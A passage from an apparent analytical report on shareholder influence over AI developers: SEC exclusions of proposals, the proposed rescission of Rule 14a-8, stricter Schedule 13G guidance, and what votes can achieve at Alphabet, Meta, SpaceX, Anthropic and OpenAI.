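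Amazon's record suggests that the SEC staff's review mattered. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals, according to Glass Lewis. The staff agreed to five of the exclusions, shareholders withdrew three proposals, and four went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. But Meta excluded nothing in 2026, and Alphabet filed only one notice. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, counted six lawsuits over exclusions by July 2026 and took this as a sign that companies and shareholders could manage without the staff, ESG Dive reports. But suing a company the size of Amazon over a request for a report is expensive, so the small number of lawsuits may also mean that most shareholders gave up.

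On 16 September 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, arguing that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and intrudes on state law. Without the rule, state law and each company's governing documents would decide whether a shareholder proposal reaches the ballot, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026). This could matter a great deal at SpaceX, a Texas company, because Texas lets listed companies accept proposals only from shareholders who own at least $1 million of stock or 3% of the votes.

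McRitchie reports that the SEC expects to save companies about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal, and that it puts no dollar value on any benefit of the rule. Comments closed on 20 November, and a final decision could come before the 2027 meetings. The savings are trivial for an AI developer. At $49,000 each, Alphabet's ten proposals cost about half a million dollars, while its capital spending in 2025 was $91.4 billion. The legal argument is more serious, and even some supporters of abolition want Congress to write a replacement.

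Another change affects investors who own more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares and must therefore report their stakes. Those who do not seek to influence control can use a short form, Schedule 13G, while others must file the more demanding Schedule 13D. Until 2025, talking to managers about matters such as executive pay did not by itself disqualify an investor from using the short form. In February 2025, the SEC's staff issued stricter guidance, covered in *New CDI Jeopardizes 13G Eligibility for Investors “Influencing” Through Director Votes* (2025). An investor may still explain its views and how they affect its votes, but it may lose access to the short form if it presses for a specific change, for example by making its support for a director depend on that change.

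BlackRock temporarily cancelled all its scheduled meetings with companies, according to Cooley's *A Response to Last Week's Corp Fin Interps*. It has only 2.5% of Alphabet's votes but about 6% of the Class A shares, enough to bring it under the rule. The guidance discourages investors from telling a board exactly what it must do to keep their votes, which is the most effective form of escalation. Norway's fund and most pension funds own less than 5% of a large developer and can be blunter, as long as they do not act as a group whose combined stake passes 5%.

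### What votes can do at each kind of developer

At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, outside shareholders can embarrass the founders but cannot overrule them. Embarrassing them has some value because they need to hire staff, sell shares and stay on good terms with regulators. It would work better if companies published the voting results for each class of share. Meta's shareholders voted in 2026 on whether to do this, and about 65% of the outside votes seem to have been in favour. Lindsey Stewart of Morningstar Sustainalytics told the pensions magazine IPE that SpaceX's unequal voting rights could become a flashpoint at its first annual meeting as a listed company, which it has yet to hold.

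At Anthropic, other shareholders cannot outvote the founders' share, and they have no say in the supply contracts that give Amazon and Google influence without votes. Someone who bought shares in the November offering will have held them for a year only in November 2027, so they could not get a proposal onto the ballot before the 2028 meeting even if Rule 14a-8 survives. A shareholder worried about safety would do better to take the evidence to the Long-Term Benefit Trust or, if large enough, to set terms before the company's next share sale.

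OpenAI has no public shareholders and no duty to put anyone's proposal to a vote. Its investors have whatever rights they negotiated. But two of them, Microsoft and Amazon, are listed companies with one vote per share and no controlling founder. Their shareholders could ask how the two companies check the safety of the developers they finance, and a majority could replace directors who refused to answer. This is probably the most promising use of an ordinary shareholder's vote, although it is indirect and Microsoft and Amazon themselves have limited power over OpenAI. Shareholders would also have to get the question onto the ballot, and in 2026 Amazon managed to exclude every proposal it tried to.
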